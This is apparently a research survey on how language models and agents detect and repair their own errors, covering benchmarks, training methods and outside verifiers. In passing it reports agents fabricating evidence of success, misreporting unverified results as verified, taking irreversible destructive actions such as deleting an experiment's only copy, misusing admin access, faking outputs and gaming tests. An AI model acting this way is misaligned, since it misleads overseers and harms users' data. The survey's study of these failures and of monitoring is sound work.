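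A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the user's message, for example the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, it is in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it had the knowledge and failed to use it.

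Tsui defines a model's blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of its success rate on errors in its own reply to its success rate on identical errors made by the user. A model that recovers from 28% of its own errors and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to long solutions containing real model errors. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

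Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such examples, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data, which consists of polished answers that typically contain no words like "wait" or "however" to mark a change of course. In two small models, shifting the internal activations towards their pattern for user text also made the models correct more of their own errors, though "Wait" seems to work through a mostly separate mechanism.

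The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as a failure rate in normal use. When models were shown errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Giving an agent's work to a fresh copy of the model as though someone else had written it might therefore catch no more than about one error in ten. The benchmark also contains no right answers that a model could change to wrong ones, so it measures something close to c but doesn't measure e. A designer who adds "Wait" to every answer would still need to count how many right answers become wrong.

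### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured error detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model in one trial whether the solution was correct, and in another to check and fix it. In a third trial, Li also gave the model a hint about which step was wrong.

| Model | First accuracy | Errors detected | Errors fixed without a hint | Errors fixed with a hint |
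|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it detected, presumably because a model asked to fix a solution works the problem again, and the second attempt can succeed even if the model hasn't detected an error in the first. GPT-3.5, by contrast, detected three times as many errors as it could fix.

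Li emphasises that DeepSeek, the most accurate model, had the lowest correction rate, 17% compared with 27% and 29%, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. They rarely slip in arithmetic, so most of their errors are misreadings of the problem or flawed logic, which a second look is less likely to fix. This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that people find wrong plans harder to catch than slips. But DeepSeek corrected only 5 of 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its rate, 6% to 35%, includes both of the other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and the shares reported for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) match 4, 3 and 2 out of nine but can't all be fractions of 30, so they may describe as few as nine errors. Better evidence would require many more errors from strong models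 newer than these.

The hint results don't show whether models can fix an error once they know where it is. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, although DeepSeek's repairs went up from 5 to 8. More importantly, the hints came from the models' own attempts to find the faulty step, so many may have pointed to the wrong place. Zhang, citing a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, treats finding a mistake as a separate bottleneck from correcting one whose location is known. The format of the reasoning may help models find mistakes. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports promising results when models write their reasoning as separate thoughts.

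Experiments with an answer key come closer to measuring repair separately from detection, because the model is reliably told that its answer is wrong, though not where. Huang and colleagues found that, under this condition, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its GSM8K errors and GPT-4 fixed four of nine. Perfect detection would therefore have prevented the losses but left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

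More recent models also have trouble judging their own work. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tests models on 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right answer on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the gain possible with perfect selection, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's achieved 43%. A reliable outside check could have found the right answers that GPT-5.4-mini failed to pick, but it could not have helped with the 45% of problems on which all eight attempts were wrong.

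## How often agents notice and repair errors during a task

An agent working on a task gets some of the outside information that these experiments withheld, such as failing tests and error messages. But a wrong action, unlike a wrong answer, changes the system the agent has to keep working in.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the account name back, so messaging the right person at that point would have fixed only one of its two errors.

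Errors also stay in the agent's context, where they can cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers from a table, and edited the conversation history to vary the number of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got the next addition wrong, even when the scoring didn't penalize them for starting from a wrong total. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering mostly avoided it.

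Errors cluster in real tasks too. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared consecutive steps in agents' runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap probably comes from hard tasks, which produce errors throughout a run.

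### Repair rates in ReInBench

The most direct measurement of repair comes from ReInBench, a dataset published in October 2026. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in the records of 1,259 runs. For each error, they noted when it began, when the agent recognised it (if that was visible) and when the agent had fixed it. The agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%) without help.

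Many of these errors are small. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. This counts as a repair whether or not the agent went on to finish the task.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Repair rate | Unrepaired errors per run |
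|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The three desktop models together repaired 54.8% of their errors, compared with 32.8% for web tasks. The gap doesn't show that web errors are harder to repair, because the web runs used a different model and harness. The web records also lacked the original screenshots, so annotators could confirm a repair only from text feedback and data about page elements, and may have missed some.

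The comparison between desktop models is fairer. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Sonnet 4.5 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 52.7%. But a repair rate doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Kimi repaired a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 and still left slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run.

Repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. Some repairs took much longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. These times cover only the errors that agents repaired, so a supervisor can't use them to estimate how likely a repair still is after, say, ten steps.

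In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent showed no sign of having recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then choose one. As with the maths problems, a model can get past an error without diagnosing it.

### Repairs and finished tasks

ReInBench contains 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

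An easy task makes both repair and completion more likely, so the tripled success rate in runs where agents repaired every error may not be due to the repairs alone. Tasks in the "some" group were also probably harder, because every run in it had at least two errors. A run with a single error can only fall into the "all" or "none" group. Agents completed a fifth of the tasks without repairing anything, so some of the errors can't have mattered much to the result.

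Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from a repair during a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Learning could explain this, but so could selection. An agent that has just repaired one type of error can probably handle that type in that application, and it might have repaired the second error just as easily without having repaired the first.

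### Predicting which errors need help

If agents fix half of their errors within a few steps, stepping in at every error would waste effort and might disrupt a repair under way. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will repair it.

ReCoF receives the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Several classifiers, trained on the text and screenshots of earlier errors with known outcomes, each estimate how likely the error is to persist. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gives a yes-or-no answer based on the same steps. A final statistical model combines the classifiers' estimates, weighting each one according to that answer, and also accounts for which model is running the agent.

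Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks it hadn't trained on. It identified 75% of the errors left unrepaired by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64% of those left by Sonnet 4.5 and 59% of those left by Kimi K2.5. GLM-5.3-Flash alone identified 57%, 57% and 44%. For each model, about 70% of ReCoF's alarms were correct. But for Sonnet 4.5, the improvement on a combined score for both outcomes was only 1.3 points, less than the variation between repeated training runs. GLM-5.3-Flash had also helped label the dataset, so its verdicts may agree more with those labels than with independent ones.

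A supervisor, whether a person or a program, could use such a prediction to decide whether to wait. Let p be the probability that the agent won't repair the error, L the loss from leaving an unrepaired error alone, and K the cost of interrupting an agent that would have recovered. If intervening works, it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)K

For a mistyped search, L and K may be about equal, so the supervisor should step in only if p is above 50%. If the agent is working on a production database, L might be 99 times K, which lowers the threshold to 1%, and the supervisor should step in at almost every error. The supervisor can also update the prediction after each step, based on whether the agent is making progress.

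Duan and colleagues told ReCoF which step contained the error. In practice, someone or something would first have to find it, which is hard even after the run has ended. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete failed runs, and at best the models located the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of terminal runs.

A predictor may also be detecting hard tasks instead of runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate scores 0.90 on a standard measure of how well it ranks failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. But it can't identify which attempts at a given task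 will fail.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task, early warnings scored only 0.50 to 0.55, and failures of stronger models were harder to predict. In their simulations on one set of coding tasks, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. These figures don't apply directly to ReCoF, which predicts whether one error will be repaired, not whether a whole run will fail. But ReInBench has no repeated attempts by one model at the same task, so some of ReCoF's accuracy may come from differences in task difficulty.

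Duan and colleagues also did not carry out any interventions, which can do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paused an agent during simulated household tasks and continued from the same state twice, once normally and once after making the agent look at its surroundings again. In 106 tasks where they had given the agent outdated information, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the information was correct, it turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. They then trained a program to choose when to intervene. Over 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures.

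Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Wink* that automatic guidance resolved 90% of the coding-agent misbehaviours that needed a single intervention. The figure excludes cases that needed more, and without paired runs like those of Xiao and colleagues, it is hard to know how many agents would have recovered without the guidance.

### Unused evidence in failed runs

ReInBench shows that agents often repair errors, but it doesn't explain why they fail to repair the rest. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require research. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and for anything in the record that contradicted it before the run failed.

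Contrary evidence appeared in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), the agents had the evidence and didn't use it. In 41 of these 60 runs, no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents realised they were repeating themselves and changed their next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition.

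Restoring an earlier state can correct only some errors. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared. Saving a state also doesn't by itself reveal that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues found only one run in which a checkpoint would have both exposed the error and allowed the agent to undo it.

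These are judgements from reading the records, since nobody reran the agents. Claude did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues report no check of how often human annotators would agree with it. In 88 of the runs, they could compare the step where Claude said the error began with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, though perfect agreement would not be expected because the definitions differ.

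Some of the agents also had no chance to recover. In 16 of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### When coding errors become unrecoverable

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) compares 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents at the command line, from seven models in three harnesses. In each failed run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

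The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The time for repair was usually shorter than these figures suggest, because the median gap between the error and the point of no recovery within a run was one step. The gap varied a lot, though, and exceeded ten steps in 239 runs. The point of no recovery is only the point after which the agent didn't recover, and a better agent or a person might still have saved the run.

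One agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2 with a command that failed without printing an error. It assumed it was in the right directory and built an entire website in the wrong one. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

This agent could have checked where it was. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to failures like this, in which the agent ignored, misread or didn't check information it could have used. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption, as the PocketOS agent did about staging. Causes involving missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

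In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and repaired it. Repairs took a median of five steps, and failed repair attempts took a median of 12.

Error signals appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. This gap is somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. Successful runs never reach that point, while in many failed runs the first signal appeared after it.

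Agents stopped promptly after the point of no recovery in only 18% of failed runs. In 24%, they spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs account for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence to support a claim of success, usually at or after the point of no recovery, so an agent's own report is least reliable when people most need to know about a failure.

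A second model monitoring the run gave little advance warning. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. When it judged a run unrecoverable, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

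### Why the repair rates differ

Agents repaired about half of the errors in ReInBench, but they didn't completely repair any in the 95 failed runs. These results can both be right, because a sample of failed runs can't give a repair rate. It excludes runs in which the agent repaired an error that would have caused the run to fail and then succeeded.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, about 433 successful runs contained a repaired error. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives roughly 1,617 runs in which something went wrong, and agents recovered and succeeded in 27% of them. A sample of only the failed runs would have suggested that agents never recover.

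Rahman and colleagues report a similar figure, with agents solving the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of runs. Both studies draw partly on the same collection of runs, so this isn't independent confirmation. Agents recovered in 72% of such runs in software engineering but only 19% in terminal work, a difference Rahman and colleagues attribute to the feedback that software tests provide. Without an error message or other outside prompt, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues treat the recovery figures as directional because the samples are small.

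These rates of roughly 30% are also compatible with ReInBench's 52%, because ReInBench counts errors and the other two studies count runs. An agent with a 55% chance of repairing each error independently would repair both errors in only about 30% of runs that contain two.

| Study | What counts as a repair | Who labelled the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The agent resolves that particular error | Two language models, then three researchers |
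| Wang and colleagues | A response removes the false belief or other wrong state | Claude alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | The agent gets back on course in a run that succeeds | Claude Opus 4.6 in draft, then human annotators |
| Rahman and colleagues | The agent solves the task after its first mistake | Human annotators, with models judging whether the agent noticed |

Records of real use also have a selection problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 91.49% of visible fixes needed an explicit correction from the user. But the study counted only problems that users had objected to, so it left out any error that the agent fixed before the user complained.

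Zhao and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models may repair more errors, as the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 in ReInBench suggests.

These rates don't measure whether agents undo the damage they cause. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they checked, which included runs that had passed their tests, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

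## Training models to recover from their own errors

Many of the agents in those studies had evidence of an error and didn't use it. One reason may be that training gave them little practice at correcting errors. Agents learn partly by imitating demonstrations, and a good demonstration usually contains no mistakes, so the learner rarely sees what to do after one.

Developers can add examples of errors followed by repairs to a model's training data, but these errors may differ from the ones the model makes itself. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of 12 screen-operating agents with those in three training datasets. The datasets mostly contained low-level errors that were obvious at once, such as invalid clicks. The agents' own errors often involved bad planning or misjudged progress, and some became noticeable only several steps later.

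*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes one remedy, tested on programming tasks. The model being trained starts a task, and a stronger model takes over partway through. This shows the first model how to continue from situations it actually gets into. The benefit may fade as training changes that model, because it would no longer start tasks the way it did in the recordings.

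### SCoRe and the collapse it was built to avoid

SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, has a model practise correcting the errors it currently makes. Before building it, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried training by imitation, as they report in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed its own answers to competition maths problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Training the model on its own successful corrections left second-attempt accuracy at 41.2%. Training it on wrong answers paired with right ones worked better, but when they added examples of right answers left unchanged, the model stopped changing any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

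Kumar and colleagues identified two obstacles. The first was distribution shift, in which the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers as training went on, but worse at correcting the new ones it was writing. The second was behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then not change it.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This deals with distribution shift because the model learns from its own attempts. It doesn't prevent collapse, because a model that answers correctly at once and then repeats its answer scores as well on the training problems as one that corrects an error.

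SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This keeps the first answers imperfect, so there is something to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds an extra α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing extra.

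The last two columns below give the correction rate c and the error introduction rate e, calculated from the published shares.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths | First answer right | Second answer right | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After imitating paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it reviewed its answers. After training, review raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the two. Most of that gain comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Even after training, the model corrected only about one wrong answer in seven. SCoRe's final answers are 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers, and 7.4 of those points come from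 better first answers.

Removing the first stage cut the gain from review from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing only the bonus cut it to 2.6. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, review raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy by 12.2 points after SCoRe, compared with 3.0 before the training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, so further rounds may help less.

In theory, the bonus could encourage a model to make errors in order to fix them. Summed over both attempts, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2, so the model earns more by getting the first answer wrong if α is above 1. There is little sign that this happened. First answers on the maths problems were equally accurate with and without the bonus, and on HumanEval they were 1.3 points less accurate than before training, which could easily be chance.

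### Rewarding only the final answer

Models can also start revising their work without being trained to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, learned without demonstrations. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), its developers rewarded only a required format and correct results, which they checked by matching answers or running code. During training, the model began to interrupt itself with remarks like "Wait, let me reconsider". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's use of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold.

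This kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Qwen-2.5-3B improved far more on a number puzzle than Llama-3.2-3B. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama did not. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when it was first trained on text with many examples of checking and backtracking.

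Rewarding the final answer also gives no separate credit for finding an error. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained this way often remained poor at verifying their own solutions.

### Whether "wait" marks a correction

More reflective words don't necessarily mean more corrections. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the model's confidence in an answer. Before the jump, the model is usually still reconsidering, and afterwards it is usually rechecking or restating. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) treats counts of such phrases as a surface measure, useful for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions.

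Checking whether the answer changes is more informative. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a solution reached a candidate answer. Over 90% of the passages that followed a candidate answer confirmed it, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of first candidates by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in another, but had raised the contribution of later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also trained two models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a real correction from none to all. The share made no consistent difference to how often the models corrected themselves.

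Corrections can be worth having even when they are rare. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later reasoning had been removing about a fifth of its errors. They also counted only corrections made after a complete answer, which leaves out any wrong step the model fixed while working towards its first candidate.

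*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that checks after an answer did little. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and made three right answers wrong. But when the models were prompted to work out what had gone wrong and change strategy, they corrected 43 of 62 previously uncorrected errors, so they can do more than shallow checking. The experiment included only wrong answers, though, so it can't show how many right ones the same prompt would make wrong. Chen and colleagues also found more effective self-monitoring in a newer model, MiniMax-M2.

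d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of reasoning. They found them in 6.3% of more than a million traces, mostly from small models. On maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of traces with such a change and 32.7% of those without. Some of that gap exists because hard problems provoke more changes. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced it from 18 points to about 8, and what remains may mean only that a model changes course when it is already lost. The changes didn't become more useful as training went on.

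They also made the model reconsider every maths answer, which raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that it corrected 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones, so accuracy rose only because fewer than about half of its original answers were right.

The best evidence of real revision comes from models that reason through internal states instead of written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer was leading at each step of this reasoning. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording, which suggests that the model was rejecting a superficial match. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

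So the presence or absence of "wait" is poor evidence of whether the model corrected itself. The pattern of reversals over a whole trace may be more useful. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), based on 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, treats occasional reversals as healthy but repeated reversals clustered late in the trace as a warning sign.

Reasoning models can also identify a bad line of thought and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question, and most could identify it as irrelevant. When the researchers inserted the same passage into the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue from it. This qualifies the finding from Self-Correction Bench that reasoning models have little or no blind spot for their own errors.

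### Training agents on damaged states

To learn to recover from its errors, an agent has to practice in the states those errors leave behind. Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval, a test that replays an agent's mistake on a computer and up to five of the steps that followed, then hands control to the model being tested. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) extends this kind of test to longer delays in work that spans several applications.

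Recovery required more than noticing the mistake. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of the errors both alone and with a second model that located items on the screen. Five steps after the mistake, it finished 29.1% of the tasks with the second model and 11.2% alone.

Bu and colleagues generated their training data by building a tree of attempts at each task. In successful attempts, they went back to points where the agent often chose badly and had it try again, which produced new kinds of error. In failed attempts, a model compared neighbouring branches, located the likely error and wrote advice, and another attempt continued from there. They then filtered out incorrect steps and trained on the rest.

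They compared different mixtures of data using the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 100,000 examples each time.

| Training examples | GUI-RobustEval tasks finished | Ordinary desktop tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without reflection | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% reflecting on human errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| The same, with 10% reflecting on agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
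| All examples from agents, 10% of them reflective | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Agents' errors were clearly more useful for training than people's. The agents' errors came from three other agents, not from the model that Bu and colleagues were training, so an agent can evidently learn from errors that resemble its own. Too much reflection did harm, as success on ordinary tasks fell to 14.8% with 30% reflective examples, which was lower than with no reflective examples.

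*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks that involve long series of tool calls, such as simulated customer service. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, made at least one error in 83.68% of runs. It recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps and fully corrected 14.19% of the runs that contained errors. ReInBench's repair rate of 52% is much higher, but ReInBench covers stronger models and different tasks, and Li and Cai relied on GPT-5.6 Terra alone to judge errors.

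ReflectPO then works as follows:

1. The model attempts each task several times, and the software saves the full state of the environment after each action.
2. The software looks for points where attempts with the same history diverged and ended with different scores. It also looks for loops, in which an attempt repeated the same actions and got the same results.
3. A stronger model reads these passages and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
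4. The software restores a state from after the questionable actions, adds the hint and lets the model continue.
5. If the new ending scores higher than the original, training makes the new actions more likely. It removes the hint when it does so, because the model won't have one in use.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, while Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised it to 41.3. The recovery rate improved much less. It was largely unchanged under Reinforce++ and 2.49 points higher than that under ReflectPO, and the ReflectPO-trained model still failed to recover from roughly four in five of its erroneous steps. Nearly half of ReflectPO's advantage in overall score came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which doesn't need recovery runs.

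### What training cannot supply

Li and Cai give an example of a successful recovery. A user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the sum to dollars but set the limit to 20,000. It reread the exchange, noticed that the limit should be in dollars and changed it to 2,857.14.

The agent could do this because the right figure was already in its context and the tool let it overwrite the old limit. If the limit had stayed at 20,000 dollars long enough for someone to overspend, correcting it would not have recovered the money.

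Training can teach an agent to look up where a volume is mounted before deleting it, but it can't supply the answer, which depends on how each company sets up its systems. If no tool or person provides that information, even a well-trained agent can only stop and ask. SCoRe has a similar limit, because an answer key guided the model's training but isn't available when the model reviews a new answer.

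Training also cannot give an agent the power to reverse an action. Reinforcement learning strengthens recoveries that sometimes succeed, so it cannot teach a recovery when no available action restores the lost data, as at PocketOS. Li and Cai could restart a failed attempt because their software had saved the environment after every action. An agent on a live system has no saved copy unless someone arranged for one before the error.

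## Adding checks from outside the agent

A verifier is a test, program, model or person that judges an agent's work separately from the agent. It can supply facts that training cannot, such as which environment uses a particular volume. It helps most when it has information the agent lacked and doesn't make the same errors.

Two early methods show why the source of feedback matters. In Reflexion, from 2023, an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In CRITIC, from 2024, a model checks its answers with outside tools, such as a program that runs code. Kamoi and colleagues found that reliable outside feedback helps, but they classed Reflexion's set-up as unrealistic because its feedback drew on the right answers.

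### What each kind of check can add

Of the outside checks, a person can provide the most new information, followed in order by a query of the live system, a test, a proof checker, and a second model that reads the same text as the agent.

A person may know things that aren't recorded in any file, such as what the task is for. People can also use every other kind of check. Developers prompted most of the visible fixes in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. But people are slow and expensive, and Panko's figures suggest that one person working alone misses about half of the errors when inspecting code. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will probably miss more.

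A query of the live system shows its current state, such as where a volume is mounted or how many records a table holds, but the benefit can be modest. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, an extra look at the surroundings spoiled more than one task for every two it rescued, even when the agent's information was outdated. A query can also target the wrong object or return an ambiguous result. For example, an empty result may mean that the data is gone or that the query was wrong.

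The finished product may not contain the evidence a verifier needs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 faked. To detect the fake, a judge had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. A model that can't reliably operate the software won't do this.

Running a program against tests shows how it behaves in the cases they cover. Rahman and colleagues credited tests for agents recovering from errors much more often in software engineering than in terminal work. But tests miss errors in other cases, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the work.

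A formal proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from stated rules. It provides no new facts about the outside world, but its result is close to certain. The nearest evidence comes from Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles, where models could check their answers exactly and revision removed most of the errors. A proof can still fail to protect anyone if it proves the wrong statement. For example, an engineer might prove that a routine deletes only volumes labelled "staging", but this wouldn't prevent the routine from deleting a production volume that someone had mislabelled as staging.

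A second model that reads only the agent's transcript has no new information, though it may notice something the agent overlooked. Its judgement can be fairly good. The Center for AI Safety cites OpenAI's GDPval, a test built on professional work, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Monitoring a run in progress seems to be harder, since Zhao and colleagues' monitoring model missed most of the runs that were already beyond recovery.

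### How a verifier changes the odds

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 80% of them are right. A verifier rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. It accepts 720 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, so 97.3% of the accepted outputs are right. If the verifier tends to miss some of the same kinds of errors the agent makes, it might reject only 45% of the wrong outputs. It then accepts 110 wrong outputs, and the share of accepted outputs that are right falls to 86.7%.

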